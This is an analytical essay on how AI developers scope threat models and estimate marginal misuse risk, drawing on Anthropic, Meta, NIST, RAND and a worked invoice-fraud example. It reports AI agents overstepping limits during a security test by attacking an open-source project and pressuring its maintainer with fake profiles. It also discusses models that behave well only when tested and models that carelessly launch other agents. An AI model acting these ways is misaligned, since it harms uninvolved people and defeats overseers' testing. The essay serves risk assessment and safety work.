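Mistakes are another difficult case. In February Anthropic included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" under sabotage, but the August definition leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. thezvi objects that recent failures at OpenAI, which ended in an intrusion at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, consisted mostly of incidental harm that no person or AI had intended. He also passes on an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which a model that is not misaligned under Anthropic's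 definition could still carelessly start many other AI agents, which then do damage.

The narrower definition is defensible because evidence that a model has no hidden goals doesn't show whether it is careful. But Anthropic then needed to assess careless models elsewhere. The change also makes the two ratings harder to compare. The risk rose from very low to low even though the category got smaller, so the rise may have been larger under February's definition.

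### The argument that the list is long enough

Critics can object to any list of pathways that the real disaster will take a different one. Anthropic replied in February that nobody understands the range of such risks deeply. It declined to argue that its list was sufficient, and claimed only that the eight pathways, together with others that have similar causes and meet similar obstacles, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk".

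By August, "Threat modeling is sufficient" had become one of the eight claims behind the misalignment rating. Anthropic says it searched for ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and found eight pathways. For each, it argues that the harm is unlikely or that staff would probably catch the problem in time. Much of the same reasoning should apply to unlisted pathways, since a model would also need to plan and act on them without being noticed.

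thezvi accepts the eight pathways as a plausible list but rejects the step from them to everything else. His comparison is with testing a machine learning system, where researchers keep some examples hidden during training to see how the system handles something new. Anthropic had thought about all eight pathways when it designed its defences, so success against them is weak evidence about a surprise.

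The objection is strongest for harms that don't require secrecy. A model that causes damage through carelessness has no plan to conceal, so evidence that models are bad at concealment is little reassurance against such harms. The February claim is easier to defend. It is also easier to check, because a critic can try to name a serious pathway with different causes and ask which existing measures would stop it.

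Anthropic also leaves deliberate tampering out of its detailed analysis, arguing that few people would have both the skill to build a dangerous hidden behaviour into a model and the wish to cause a catastrophe. But thezvi points out that someone could tamper with a model for a smaller purpose and get a much worse result than intended.

### Which version of the model to assess

A model's name doesn't fully identify what needs assessing. Developers run the same underlying model with and without filters, retrain it for particular customers, and connect it to different tools, and each of these changes can alter what a user gets.

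For known weapons, Anthropic examined two models in February: Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model behind its stronger protections, and Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable behind its weaker ones. This choice is sensible because someone seeking a weapon may do better with a weaker model that answers than with a stronger one that refuses. For sabotage, the company also examined a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that refuses fewer requests, which it uses to test for dangerous abilities, and a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for government customers.

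An assessment of a model may no longer hold after retraining. Anthropic considers alignment so sensitive to the details of fine-tuning that it expects nearly every new version to need a new check. The exception is small patches that use less than 5 percent of the computing power of the earlier fine-tuning, if there is good reason to expect no important change in behaviour.

A model with safeguards needs to be tested both without them, to show what it can do if they fail, and with them, to show what an attacker could still use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same model with and without certain safeguards. In their system card, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for new weapons, though much less clearly than earlier models had. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". An assessment of Fable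 5 alone could have missed this risk.

The tools a model can use matter just as much. A model with a command line and an internet connection can try to break into a computer, not just explain how. In August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people during a cybersecurity test. According to a letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, one agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person in charge. No user had asked for an attack on that project. A threat model that described Mythos 5 only as a source of advice would not have covered this incident.

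A developer must also choose whether to cover models that only it uses. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. The company's February report extended the scope to every model it runs, including those used only internally. Since sabotage is mainly a danger of internal use, the earlier scope could have left out the most important model.

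The August report used the wider scope to cover two unreleased models, Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 resembles the Mythos models, and Anthropic didn't expect to use it widely. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff use it heavily, but the company had no plans to release it. thezvi describes a test made up of technical problems that Anthropic had already solved, excluding those that Claude Mythos Preview could handle reliably. Model 2 found the root cause of 62.8 percent of the problems, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85 percent would indicate that a model could replace its research staff.

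A release threat model can leave out models that a company uses only internally, since outsiders can't use them. But the public then shouldn't treat its conclusion as a judgment of the company as a whole. An analyst quoted by Axios argued that Anthropic could reach human-level AI first by continuing to use its best models internally while competitors slowed down.

### What period the analysis covers

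Anthropic published the August report on the 14th, but it covers events only up to 15 July. In the 30 days between, Claude Opus 5 was released and the UK institute made its disclosure about Mythos 5. thezvi remarked that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

The analysis also covers only present models. It includes the possibility that they corrupt their successors, but it doesn't forecast the risk from the successors themselves. That is reasonable for a decision about an existing model, but readers who want to know whether the company is ready for its next one need a different analysis.

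A calendar date is a poor guide to when an assessment becomes outdated, because three months may pass with no important changes and then several may come in a week. In February Anthropic therefore listed events that would call its sabotage assessment into question. One was a new model trained with at least five times as many rounds of trial-and-error practice. Another was credible evidence that a major government using Claude had come to rely on any language model so heavily that the model could sway high-stakes decisions. The second event could happen without Anthropic changing anything, so an assessment has to cover how customers use a model as well as what the developer built.

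### How the form of release changes the threat model

With hosted access, the developer can assess the version it offers to users, including its filters. The developer can still change or withdraw that version, so the assessment can reasonably cover the period until the next review.

Open weights remove both limits. The developer has to assess the most dangerous version that anybody could make from the published model, over a period with no end. Suppose a model is poor at biology on release day, and two years later someone finds a cheap way to teach it the missing skills. The developer of a hosted model can respond to that discovery, but the developer of an open-weight model has to allow for it in advance. In practice, this means leaving a wider margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous.

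A threat model depends on the range of users even when the weights stay on the developer's servers. When Fable 5 became generally available, Anthropic acknowledged that this opened new pathways to harm but kept its overall rating of alignment risk. One copy of the system card gives that rating as low and another as very low.

A developer also sees less of what its model does when the customer is an institution. Anthropic admitted that its limited view of government use made it harder to test a model under realistic conditions before deployment. For government use, it also couldn't easily rule out that an adversary had planted a hidden behaviour in the model.

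### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners, mainly because of cybersecurity concerns. SiliconANGLE calls it the first language model able to find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities automatically. That ability helps both defenders and attackers, and a restricted release gives defenders a head start. Anthropic provided access through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work, and in June extended it to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries (Anthropic, 2026).

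Anthropic published far more evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2. Its system card covers experts' attempts to get dangerous biological help from the model, and trials of how much the model helped people with a virology protocol and with planning a biological catastrophe. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the card, the model had reached the ceiling on many of the concrete tests, so the conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low relied partly on judgement. In a separate update on alignment, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and wrote that it would have to work faster on countermeasures to keep risks low.

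Anthropic restricted the release because of hacking, which isn't among the four threat models. These ratings don't explain the restriction, since Anthropic had rated the danger low for every risk its policy treats as catastrophic and had released earlier models to the public with similar ratings. The decision may well have been right. thezvi, who disputes much of Anthropic's reasoning, thinks the company has generally made good choices about what to release. But someone who read only the risk reports would not have found the analysis behind Anthropic's best-known release decision of the year.

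The restriction kept the model from anonymous criminals but did less about people who already had access for another purpose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors hired to give feedback on Anthropic's models had used Mythos Preview for things outside their assigned work. Vetting partners also does not prevent trouble that begins with the model, as the UK institute's experience with Mythos 5 later showed.

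A partner programme also gets riskier as it grows. Suppose each of 150 organisations independently has a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of an account. The chance that at least one does in a given year is 1 − 0.99<sup>150</sup>, or about 78 percent. Anthropic could close a stolen account, so this would be much less serious than a leak of the model itself. Still, treating "trusted partners" as a single careful user when setting the scope will underestimate the risk.

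### Signs of a badly drawn scope

The clearest sign that a threat model covers too few harms is a release decision that depends on a harm it leaves out, as happened with hacking and Mythos Preview. Leaving a harm out is acceptable if the developer explains why and names the document that covers it. A developer may cover a harm separately because it isn't catastrophic, but that doesn't justify omitting it from every document.

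Groups of people left out of a threat model are harder to notice than missing harms. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's February analysis left out risks that could arise on the platforms where contractors rate its models. A reviewer can catch such omissions by asking for a list of everyone who can send the model a request, including contractors, testers and customers exempt from the filters, and comparing it with the people described in the threat model.

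It is also a bad sign if the tested version differs from the released one in a way that makes the results look better. Readers can learn little about an open-weight release from tests of a filtered model, or about an agent with internet access from tests without it.

Reviewers should also be wary when a category's definition changes between editions. A developer that narrows a definition should, at least once, also give the new rating under the old definition. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a different rating reflects a change in the danger or only in the definition.

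Finally, some boundaries depend on facts that the developer can't observe. Anthropic's August analysis separates misalignment that appears across many situations, which testing should reveal, from misalignment that appears only in particular ones. thezvi notes that a model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Such a model would behave well in every test but could misbehave throughout its ordinary work, so the developer would put it in the wrong category.

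## Describing who could cause harm and by what steps

After choosing which harms to cover, a developer has to describe who might cause each one and how. Writing that criminals could use the model for hacking is too vague, because some criminals write their own attack software while others can barely install a program, and a model may greatly help one group without helping the other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from an association of AI developers, recommends stating what tools, skills and resources an attack requires, how capable the attackers are, what they intend and which vulnerabilities are in scope.

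### Six attributes of a threat actor

James Zhang, in his master's project at Tsinghua University, describes a threat actor by six attributes and divides each into tiers. He designed the scheme to cover hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but most of it also applies to other crimes.

| Attribute | What it measures | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill with AI models | Types prompts into existing apps; runs a model independently; builds tools and automated workflows around models; retrains or edits the weights; makes breakthroughs in the field |
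| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful activity before any help from AI | Uninformed; knows the concepts and can follow a protocol; can plan an approach; can carry it out and fix problems alone; innovates |
| Organisation | How many people there are and how they work together | One to four people who do everything; 4 to 12 with an informal leader; 12 to 30 with defined roles; 30 to 100 under central command; 100 or more with institutional memory |
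| Infrastructure | Equipment and access the actor already has | Publicly available resources; restricted resources that belong to someone else; its own purpose-built facilities; large facilities that can run for long periods |
| Money | What the actor could buy | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more |
| Time | How long the actor keeps at it, including preparation | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer |

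An actor who is strong in one attribute may be weak in another. A microbiologist may not know how to run a language model. A doctoral student with almost no money may still have excellent infrastructure through access to a university laboratory, but the university can revoke that access.

Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. In 2026 dollars, the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. The time tiers have weaker support. They come partly from 272 American terrorism cases with usable data on planning, and partly from the security company Mandiant's figures on how long hackers stay in a network unnoticed (a median of 14 days in 2025). Zhang acknowledges that planning an attack and staying hidden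 in a network are different phases. He also gives the middle half of the planning times as 20 to 95 days, but his own quartile boundaries put it at about 20 to 285 days.

A full profile gives a tier, or a range of tiers, for each attribute. In one of Zhang's examples, a radicalised graduate researcher works alone for several months, with solid training in microbiology, a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000. In the other, five criminals want a payoff within a week. They have more money than the researcher and are better with AI, but know little about their target. The two profiles call for different tests, even though a hasty reader might call both "moderately capable". The researcher already knows the basics, so Zhang would test whether the model helps a trained person with planning. For the criminals, he would test whether it fills gaps in their knowledge.

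Even Zhang has trouble applying the tiers. He describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which matches the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but places the researcher in the next tier, which is for people who run their own models. A profile should therefore include a plain description so that readers can catch a wrong tier.

The taxonomy also leaves out motive, because it covers only what an actor can do. Motive changes which steps the actor will attempt. A fraudster who wants money will drop a well-defended company and try an easier one, while someone with a grudge against the first company will keep attacking it.

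Adding the tiers up into a danger score would also be a mistake. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) draws on a year of investigating real attacks that used AI, and reports patterns that challenge the habit of judging attackers by their technical sophistication or range of techniques. All three authors work at Anthropic, which can see how people misuse its models.

### The attackers in developers' policies

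Zhang also read the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers as they stood on 21 April 2026, and copied out every description of someone who might misuse a model for weapons or hacking. The frameworks range from describing such a person fairly concretely to not describing one at all.

| Developer | Harm | The attacker in its policy | What a tester would still have to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | Hacking | Skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, $1 million of computing power | Number of people, equipment |
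| Amazon | Hacking | "Moderately skilled", for example with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking | Money, time, number of people, equipment |
| Anthropic | New weapons | "Moderately resourced expert-backed teams", among others | How much money, how many experts, how long |
| Google DeepMind | Hacking | "Well-resourced state actors" | Nearly everything except that a state is behind them |
| Cohere, Naver, Nvidia | Both | None | Everything |

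Magic, a small company that builds coding models, wrote its policy in 2024 and still has the most useful profile of the twelve. A tester could follow it by recruiting a strong computer science student, allowing three months and setting a spending limit. A term like "well-resourced" is less useful because one reader may take it to mean $100,000 and another $100 million, and both can claim to have followed the policy.

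Several of the companies whose descriptions are vague also promise realistic testing. Microsoft, for example, commits to adjusting its tests for the resources that real attackers would have. Outsiders can't check that promise without knowing which attackers Microsoft has in mind and how much they could spend.

Anthropic describes several kinds of people who might seek weapons but no hackers, which is consistent with its decision to leave hacking off its list of catastrophic risks. The most worrying gap is among developers of open-weight models, who can't withdraw a released model if they misjudge who might misuse it. Zhang finds that major ones such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published almost nothing about who those people might be.

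### RAND's tiers and NIST's threat profiles

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND use a single scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They wrote it to work out how well a developer must guard a model against theft, and it has five tiers:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals who take an opportunity when they see one, such as one person skilled in information security with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment.
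3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
4. Leading state-level hacking organisations on a routine operation.
5. The most capable of those organisations on a top-priority operation, with up to about 1,000 specialists, several years and $1 billion.

A single scale is quick to use, and RAND has since applied the five tiers to the protection of research know-how. Google DeepMind uses them in its policy to argue that the people who would gain most from AI help with weapons are unlikely to be capable of a tier-three theft. This sensibly separates who could steal a model from who would do harm with it, but a thief could sell the model or put it online, so people who couldn't steal it might still get it.

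The drawback of tiers is that each one combines skill, staff, money and time, so a radicalised researcher with professional expertise but little money doesn't fit well into any of them. For a misuse scenario, describing these attributes separately is worth the extra work.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed a format that covers the steps as well as the actor. In the first draft of its voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a "threat profile" consisted of the capabilities that cause concern, an actor, and the malicious tasks the actor might accomplish. In the second draft (2025), it consists of the actor, the whole chain of tasks that leads to harm, how much the model's abilities matter to each task, and the harm itself.

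The newer format is better because it requires the developer to look at the tasks the model can't help with. It also lists the same model ability in several profiles where necessary. In NIST's example, a criminal organisation and a state might use automated searches for software flaws in different ways.

The guidelines still appear to be a draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* set 15 March 2025 as the deadline for comments on the second version. In Digital Policy Alert's regulation database, the page *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists their status since then as "processing consultation". In a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), the journalist Jeremy Werner described the project as active as of August 2025 and mentioned the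 second draft. A developer can borrow the format but shouldn't present it as a finished US standard.

### Why a test result needs an actor

If a developer reports that its model gives "limited help" with an attack, readers can't use this result until they know who received the help. Zhang describes a March 2026 study by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities in which novices completed biosecurity knowledge tasks. Those with access to several language models were about four times as accurate as those with only an internet search. This is good evidence about what novices can find out, but it doesn't show whether a trained biologist would gain anything or how the novices would perform in a laboratory.

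The attacker's money and patience can also change a test result, because they limit how many attempts the attacker can make. Testers often report pass@k, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. If a model completes a hacking task in 5 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, pass@5 is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23 percent, and pass@100 is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or more than 99 percent. A developer could publish either figure, and readers who saw both might think they came from different models.

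The relevant success rate depends on whether the attacker has the money and time for a hundred attempts and the knowledge to recognise the one that worked. It also depends on where the attempts take place. An attacker can fail 99 times unnoticed on a copy of the target's software, but that many failures against a live network will probably set off an alarm.

Results from different laboratories are also hard to compare when reports don't say which actors they assume. If one laboratory tests undergraduates and another tests experienced researchers, they may find very different amounts of uplift from the same model. Both may be right because, as Zhang writes, each is in effect measuring a change from "a different zero".

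A red team tests a model's safeguards by playing the attacker and trying to get around them. NIST suggests that the developer compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of the real attacker. If the team falls short, the developer can give it more access to the model or an easier version of the task. NIST acknowledges that some attackers are hard to imitate, and that imitating others would be dangerous or unethical.

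Zhang also recommends that developers write the profile before running the test, as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. Otherwise a developer that got a disappointing result could then write the profile to describe a less capable attacker.

### From an actor to a sequence of steps

For each step of a threat scenario, from getting access to the model to causing the final harm, the developer should write down what the actor has to do, what ability that takes, whether the model supplies that ability, and who could stop the actor. Security teams already do this with kill chains. The defence company Lockheed Martin's kill chain has seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attackers' aim, and defenders try to stop the attack at any of them.

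The hardest step deserves the most attention. In a three-step attack, for example, the attacker might have a 90 percent chance of completing the first step, a 90 percent chance of completing the second if the first works, and a 5 percent chance of completing the third if both do. The chance of completing the whole attack is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 4 percent. A model that makes the first step certain raises this to 4.5 percent. A model that instead raises the chance at the last step from 5 to 10 percent doubles the original figure to about 8 percent, even though a test would show a smaller gain at that step (5 percentage points rather than 10).

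This reasoning needs care with crimes that people attempt in bulk. If a model makes an easy but slow step ten times faster, each attempt is barely more likely to succeed, but the attacker may be able to make many more attempts. Attackers can also find a way around an obstacle. A group that can't guess a password may persuade an employee to reveal it, so a scenario with only one route can make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

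Developers can describe weapons scenarios in the same way without publishing technical steps. The actor needs knowledge, materials, equipment and practical skill. A language model mainly helps with the knowledge, though it may also help someone plan or solve problems. Zhang cites research on past weapons programmes that identifies unwritten, hands-on skill as a major obstacle. NIST adds that existing controls on physical materials may affect the risk much more than the model does. A scenario that ends when the model gives a correct answer leaves out these obstacles and the best places to put safeguards.

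### Meta's corporate break-in scenario

In April 2026, Meta rewrote the hacking scenarios from its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) and published the new set in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta called the new framework "more rigorous" when it announced the change in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Both sets include a break-in at a large organisation, for example to steal trade secrets or demand a ransom.

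| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A fully patched corporate network that follows best security practice | An organisation with security typical of its kind |
| The model's part | Automates the whole operation | Contributes substantially |
| Point of comparison | Much cheaper than hiring criminals on the black market, or very fast | Much cheaper or faster than would be feasible without frontier AI |
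| Harm | The break-in itself | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Examples of abilities required | Solving complex hacking exercises as well as a professional | Running an intrusion undetected; personalised phishing in bulk; malware that evades common defences; mapping a network faster than an expert |

The new version is more realistic. Under the old wording, a model that could break into an ordinary company with out-of-date software wouldn't have completed the scenario, although criminals make plenty of money from such companies. The new comparison is also stricter, because Meta now compares its model with a world without frontier AI. It can't treat its model's help as harmless just because a competitor's model offers the same.

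But the break-in scenario still doesn't specify who the attacker is. Meta distinguishes low-, moderate- and high-skilled groups in its weapons scenarios, but here the attacker could be a teenager or a ransomware gang. When testing safeguards, Meta does match the attacker's access to the form of release. For a closed model, it assumes someone who uses the best available tricks to get past refusals. For open weights, it adds someone who can retrain the model. Meta thus describes what the attacker can do to the model, but gives no figure for the attacker's money, time or staff.

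The scenario also lists the techniques in an odd order, with Meta putting getting into the network first, then finding sensitive data and removing it, and only then gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines. An intruder would usually need to do those last two before reaching the data. Meta withholds the full steps, partly for security. Its description of a realistic test has a more natural order, in which the model has to get in, gain higher privileges, move through the network and complete its objective while avoiding basic detection.

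A model reaches this test only if it does well on simpler exercises, each with a single target and few defences. The cut-off is a 75 percent chance of success within ten attempts in any category of exercise. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a model that succeeded on about 13 percent of attempts would reach the cut-off, so this first filter is fairly sensitive. Meta provisionally rates a model above the cut-off as high risk until it has finished the harder tests.

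One of those harder tests is whether the model can automate any step that Meta has identified, through threat modelling, as a current bottleneck for attackers. Meta takes the same approach to large-scale fraud, another of its scenarios, by asking experts what holds scammers back most and then testing whether the model could remove that obstacle. It watches for abilities such as running tens of thousands of convincing accounts and moving money through chains of accounts with little human help, neither of which would be covered by testing whether the model can write a persuasive email.

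### How much risk modelling developers publish

Few companies publish even this much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (exemplary treatment). One researcher initially scored three areas and another scored the fourth, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

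The median overall score was 18 percent. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI second with 33, and Cohere last with 8. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, and most of the companies could have tripled their scores or come close this way. The low scores therefore aren't only the result of an impossibly high standard.

SaferAI scored twelve developers on risk modelling, which means working out how a model could lead to harm. Meta scored highest with 41 percent, xAI scored 31 percent, and the other ten scored between 4 and 29 percent. SaferAI credited Meta with publishing a scenario for each catastrophic outcome, and xAI with setting out five concrete steps in the development of a chemical or biological weapon, which it considered the best example in the industry. No developer published probability and severity scores for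 its scenarios, and none scored above 10 percent for using red-team results to update them. The thresholds that are supposed to follow from the scenarios were also weak.

These scores measure how well a company documents its commitments. SaferAI didn't check whether companies follow their frameworks, and acknowledges that a firm with good private practice and a thin public document would score badly. It gave credit for having a process, regardless of its quality. Magic scored 11 percent overall, although it gave the clearest description of an attacker in Zhang's survey. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the Abu Dhabi company G42, which came third.

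Some of the scores are now out of date. SaferAI assessed Meta's old break-in scenario, so the 41 percent doesn't apply to the April 2026 version. It also assessed Anthropic's policy before the company replaced it in February. The missing probabilities matter in practice because, without some idea of which scenarios are likely and which are severe, a developer has no good way to choose which one to test first.

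### An example: three people and a false invoice

Invoice fraud is a useful practice case because its steps are familiar and require no laboratory. In this invented example, three people want to trick a company into paying a false invoice that seems to come from one of its suppliers. They have worked in offices and know roughly how companies pay their bills, but they have never run a fraud and cannot program. They have $10,000, three months, ordinary laptops and phones, and an account with a public chat app. They only want money, so they will give up on any company that becomes suspicious.

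On Zhang's scale, the group is in the lowest tier for technical sophistication, organisation and infrastructure, the second tier for knowledge and money, and the fourth tier for time. The harm occurs if a company pays and the group gets away with the money.

| Step | What the group needs | What the model could contribute | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | A company, one of its suppliers, and the name of someone who handles invoices | Searching and summarising public information | The company, by publishing less about its suppliers and staff |
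| Write a credible message | The right language, tone and business details | Fluent text in the style of a supplier | The model's developer, through refusals; the email provider, through filters |
| Sustain the correspondence | Quick, consistent answers to questions over days or weeks | Drafting replies and keeping track of the story | An employee who phones the supplier on a known number; the developer, if it notices the pattern |
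| Collect the money | An account that can receive the payment, and a way to move the money before the bank freezes it | Little beyond general explanations | Banks, through checks on account holders and unusual payments |

The message may not be what holds this group back, though it is the obvious thing to test because writing is what language models do best. If all three write well, a better email will add little, and they may still fail because they have nowhere safe to receive the money. If they write poorly in the target's language, the model could make a hopeless attempt plausible. Before the developer assigns a probability to any step, it needs evidence about what holds such groups back, for example from fraud investigators or bank records of failed attempts.

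The table would also change with a different attacker. An established gang may already have people to receive and move stolen money, and its main limit may be how many conversations its staff can keep going at once. A model that drafts consistent replies could help that gang far more than it helps the three beginners, so a developer worried about both needs a separate profile for each.

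## Estimating how much harm the release would add

The steps of a scenario show where a model could help someone, but some of the harm would happen without the release. Marginal risk includes only the harm that the release adds. The three people with the false invoice, for example, could write their own emails, pay somebody to do it, or use a model already on the market.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

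Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted threat modelling from computer security to models with downloadable weights. Their method has six steps, which also suit a hosted release:

1. Threat. Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person or group would be.
2. Existing risk. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without the model.
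3. Existing defences. Describe what limits the harm now, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. Show what the model adds, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Ease of defence. Judge how easily people could build new defences or improve old ones, including with the model's help.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. State what the estimate takes for granted, such as how quickly attackers will adopt the model.

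Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. One was making sexual images of people without their consent. The existing risk was already high, because people had done this with Photoshop long before generative AI, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. But open image models let people with little technical skill produce images of a particular person, and many run on an ordinary laptop or phone. The researchers judged the marginal risk considerable and saw few plausible defences.

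By contrast, the researchers rated the marginal risk low for searching software for security flaws. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and defenders could run the same tools on their own systems first. The researchers knew of no case in which criminals had used an open model to automate the search.

That rating is out of date. Claude Mythos Preview can automatically find many severe vulnerabilities, and James Zhang cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Anyone releasing a strong open-weight model now would have to redo the analysis.

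Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. One had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was on the public internet. The study may still have been correct about the models, but on its own it couldn't show that they had increased the danger.

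The right comparison depends on the decision. A developer choosing between open weights and hosted access should compare the two with each other and with no release. It shouldn't assume hosted access is safe, because users sometimes get past a hosted model's filters.

### A worked example

Expected harm is the average yearly harm that a set of assumptions implies:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success per attempt × loss per success

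marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm at the baseline

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same product of frequency, probability and harm, which risk managers use in several other industries.

The numbers in this invoice fraud calculation are invented. Suppose that groups like the one in the earlier example make a total of 2,000 attempts a year. They find a suitable target in 50% of attempts, get a reply to their message in 10% of those, keep the employee convinced in 20% of the cases that get a reply, and collect the money in 10% of those. The chance of success per attempt is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the expected number of successes is 2 a year. At $50,000 each, the expected harm is $100,000 a year.

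Now suppose the new model writes better messages and raises the second probability from 0.1 to 0.3. The chance of success becomes 0.003, and 6 attempts succeed. The release adds 4 frauds a year, or $200,000.

| Case | Attempts | Chance of success | Successful frauds | Added by the release | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 | – | – |
| Release without safeguards | 2,000 | 0.3% | 6 | 4 | $200,000 |
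| Safeguards deny help in 90% of attempts | 2,000 | 0.12% on average | 2.4 | 0.4 | $20,000 |
| Attempts double, no safeguards | 4,000 | 0.3% | 12 | 10 | $500,000 |
| An equal model is already available | 2,000 | 0.3% | 6 | About 0 | About $0 |

With the safeguards, fraudsters get the model's help in only 200 attempts, which produce 0.6 successes, while the other 1,800 produce 1.8 as before. This estimate assumes hosted access; with open weights, the added harm may return to 4 successes.

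Attempts might double because each one takes less time, or because the model attracts people who couldn't have tried before. If they do, the release adds 10 frauds instead of 4, but a test of the model's emails would give the same result either way. Safeguards may prevent only some of the added harm. If people make 4,000 attempts and the model refuses to help with 90 percent of them, there are 4.8 frauds, 2.8 above the baseline.

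In the last row, fraudsters already use another model that is just as good, so the baseline is 6 and the new release adds almost no harm. The victims still lose $200,000 more a year than they did before either model existed.

### Steps that depend on each other, and inputs nobody knows

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is the chance of completing a step *given that the earlier steps succeeded*. A model that helps people complete one step can change who reaches the next.

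In the example, 1,000 attempts get as far as sending a message. At the baseline, 100 employees reply, and they may be the least careful ones. A better message gets replies from 200 more, who may be more likely to phone the supplier and check. If the fraudsters keep only a tenth of these extra employees convinced, instead of a fifth, the release adds 2 frauds rather than 4. The estimate of 4 could also be too low. A model that writes a good first message probably drafts good replies too, and if it also raises the third probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the release adds 7 frauds.

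The inputs are also uncertain, and the uncertainties multiply. If the developer knows only that the model raises the second probability to somewhere between 0.15 and 0.5, the release could add between 1 and 8 frauds. If the yearly number of attempts could also be anywhere from 1,000 to 10,000, the range widens to between 0.5 and 40. Publishing only the figure of 4 would overstate how much the developer knows.

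An average also describes rare disasters poorly. A release certain to cause 100 deaths has the same expected harm as one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, but few people would consider the two equivalent. So for severe harms, a developer should also estimate the chance that losses exceed some stated amount.

### What testing can measure

James Zhang describes three main ways to test for dangerous misuse: automated tests, red-teaming by experts and uplift trials. All three mostly help a developer estimate the probabilities of individual steps. They help little in estimating how many people will make an attempt. For that, the developer needs crime statistics, intelligence about terrorist groups or its own records of misuse.

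An automated test shows what the model can do alone. Experts can also judge whether the model's advice would get a real attacker past a particular obstacle, or whether it contains a mistake that only a practitioner would notice. But experts bring their own knowledge to the test, so their success with the model is weak evidence of how a beginner would do with it. An uplift trial avoids this problem by comparing people of the same background with and without the model.

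*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run for Scale AI, a company that supplies and tests AI systems, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, with partners at Oxford and Berkeley. All the work was on computers. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions from several biology tests over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only internet search. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without models. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

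The fourfold gain in accuracy that James Zhang cites from this trial is an odds ratio of 4.16. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. On a test of practical virology problems, the novices' average score rose from 5.1 percent to 27.7 percent, while experts without AI scored 22.2 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

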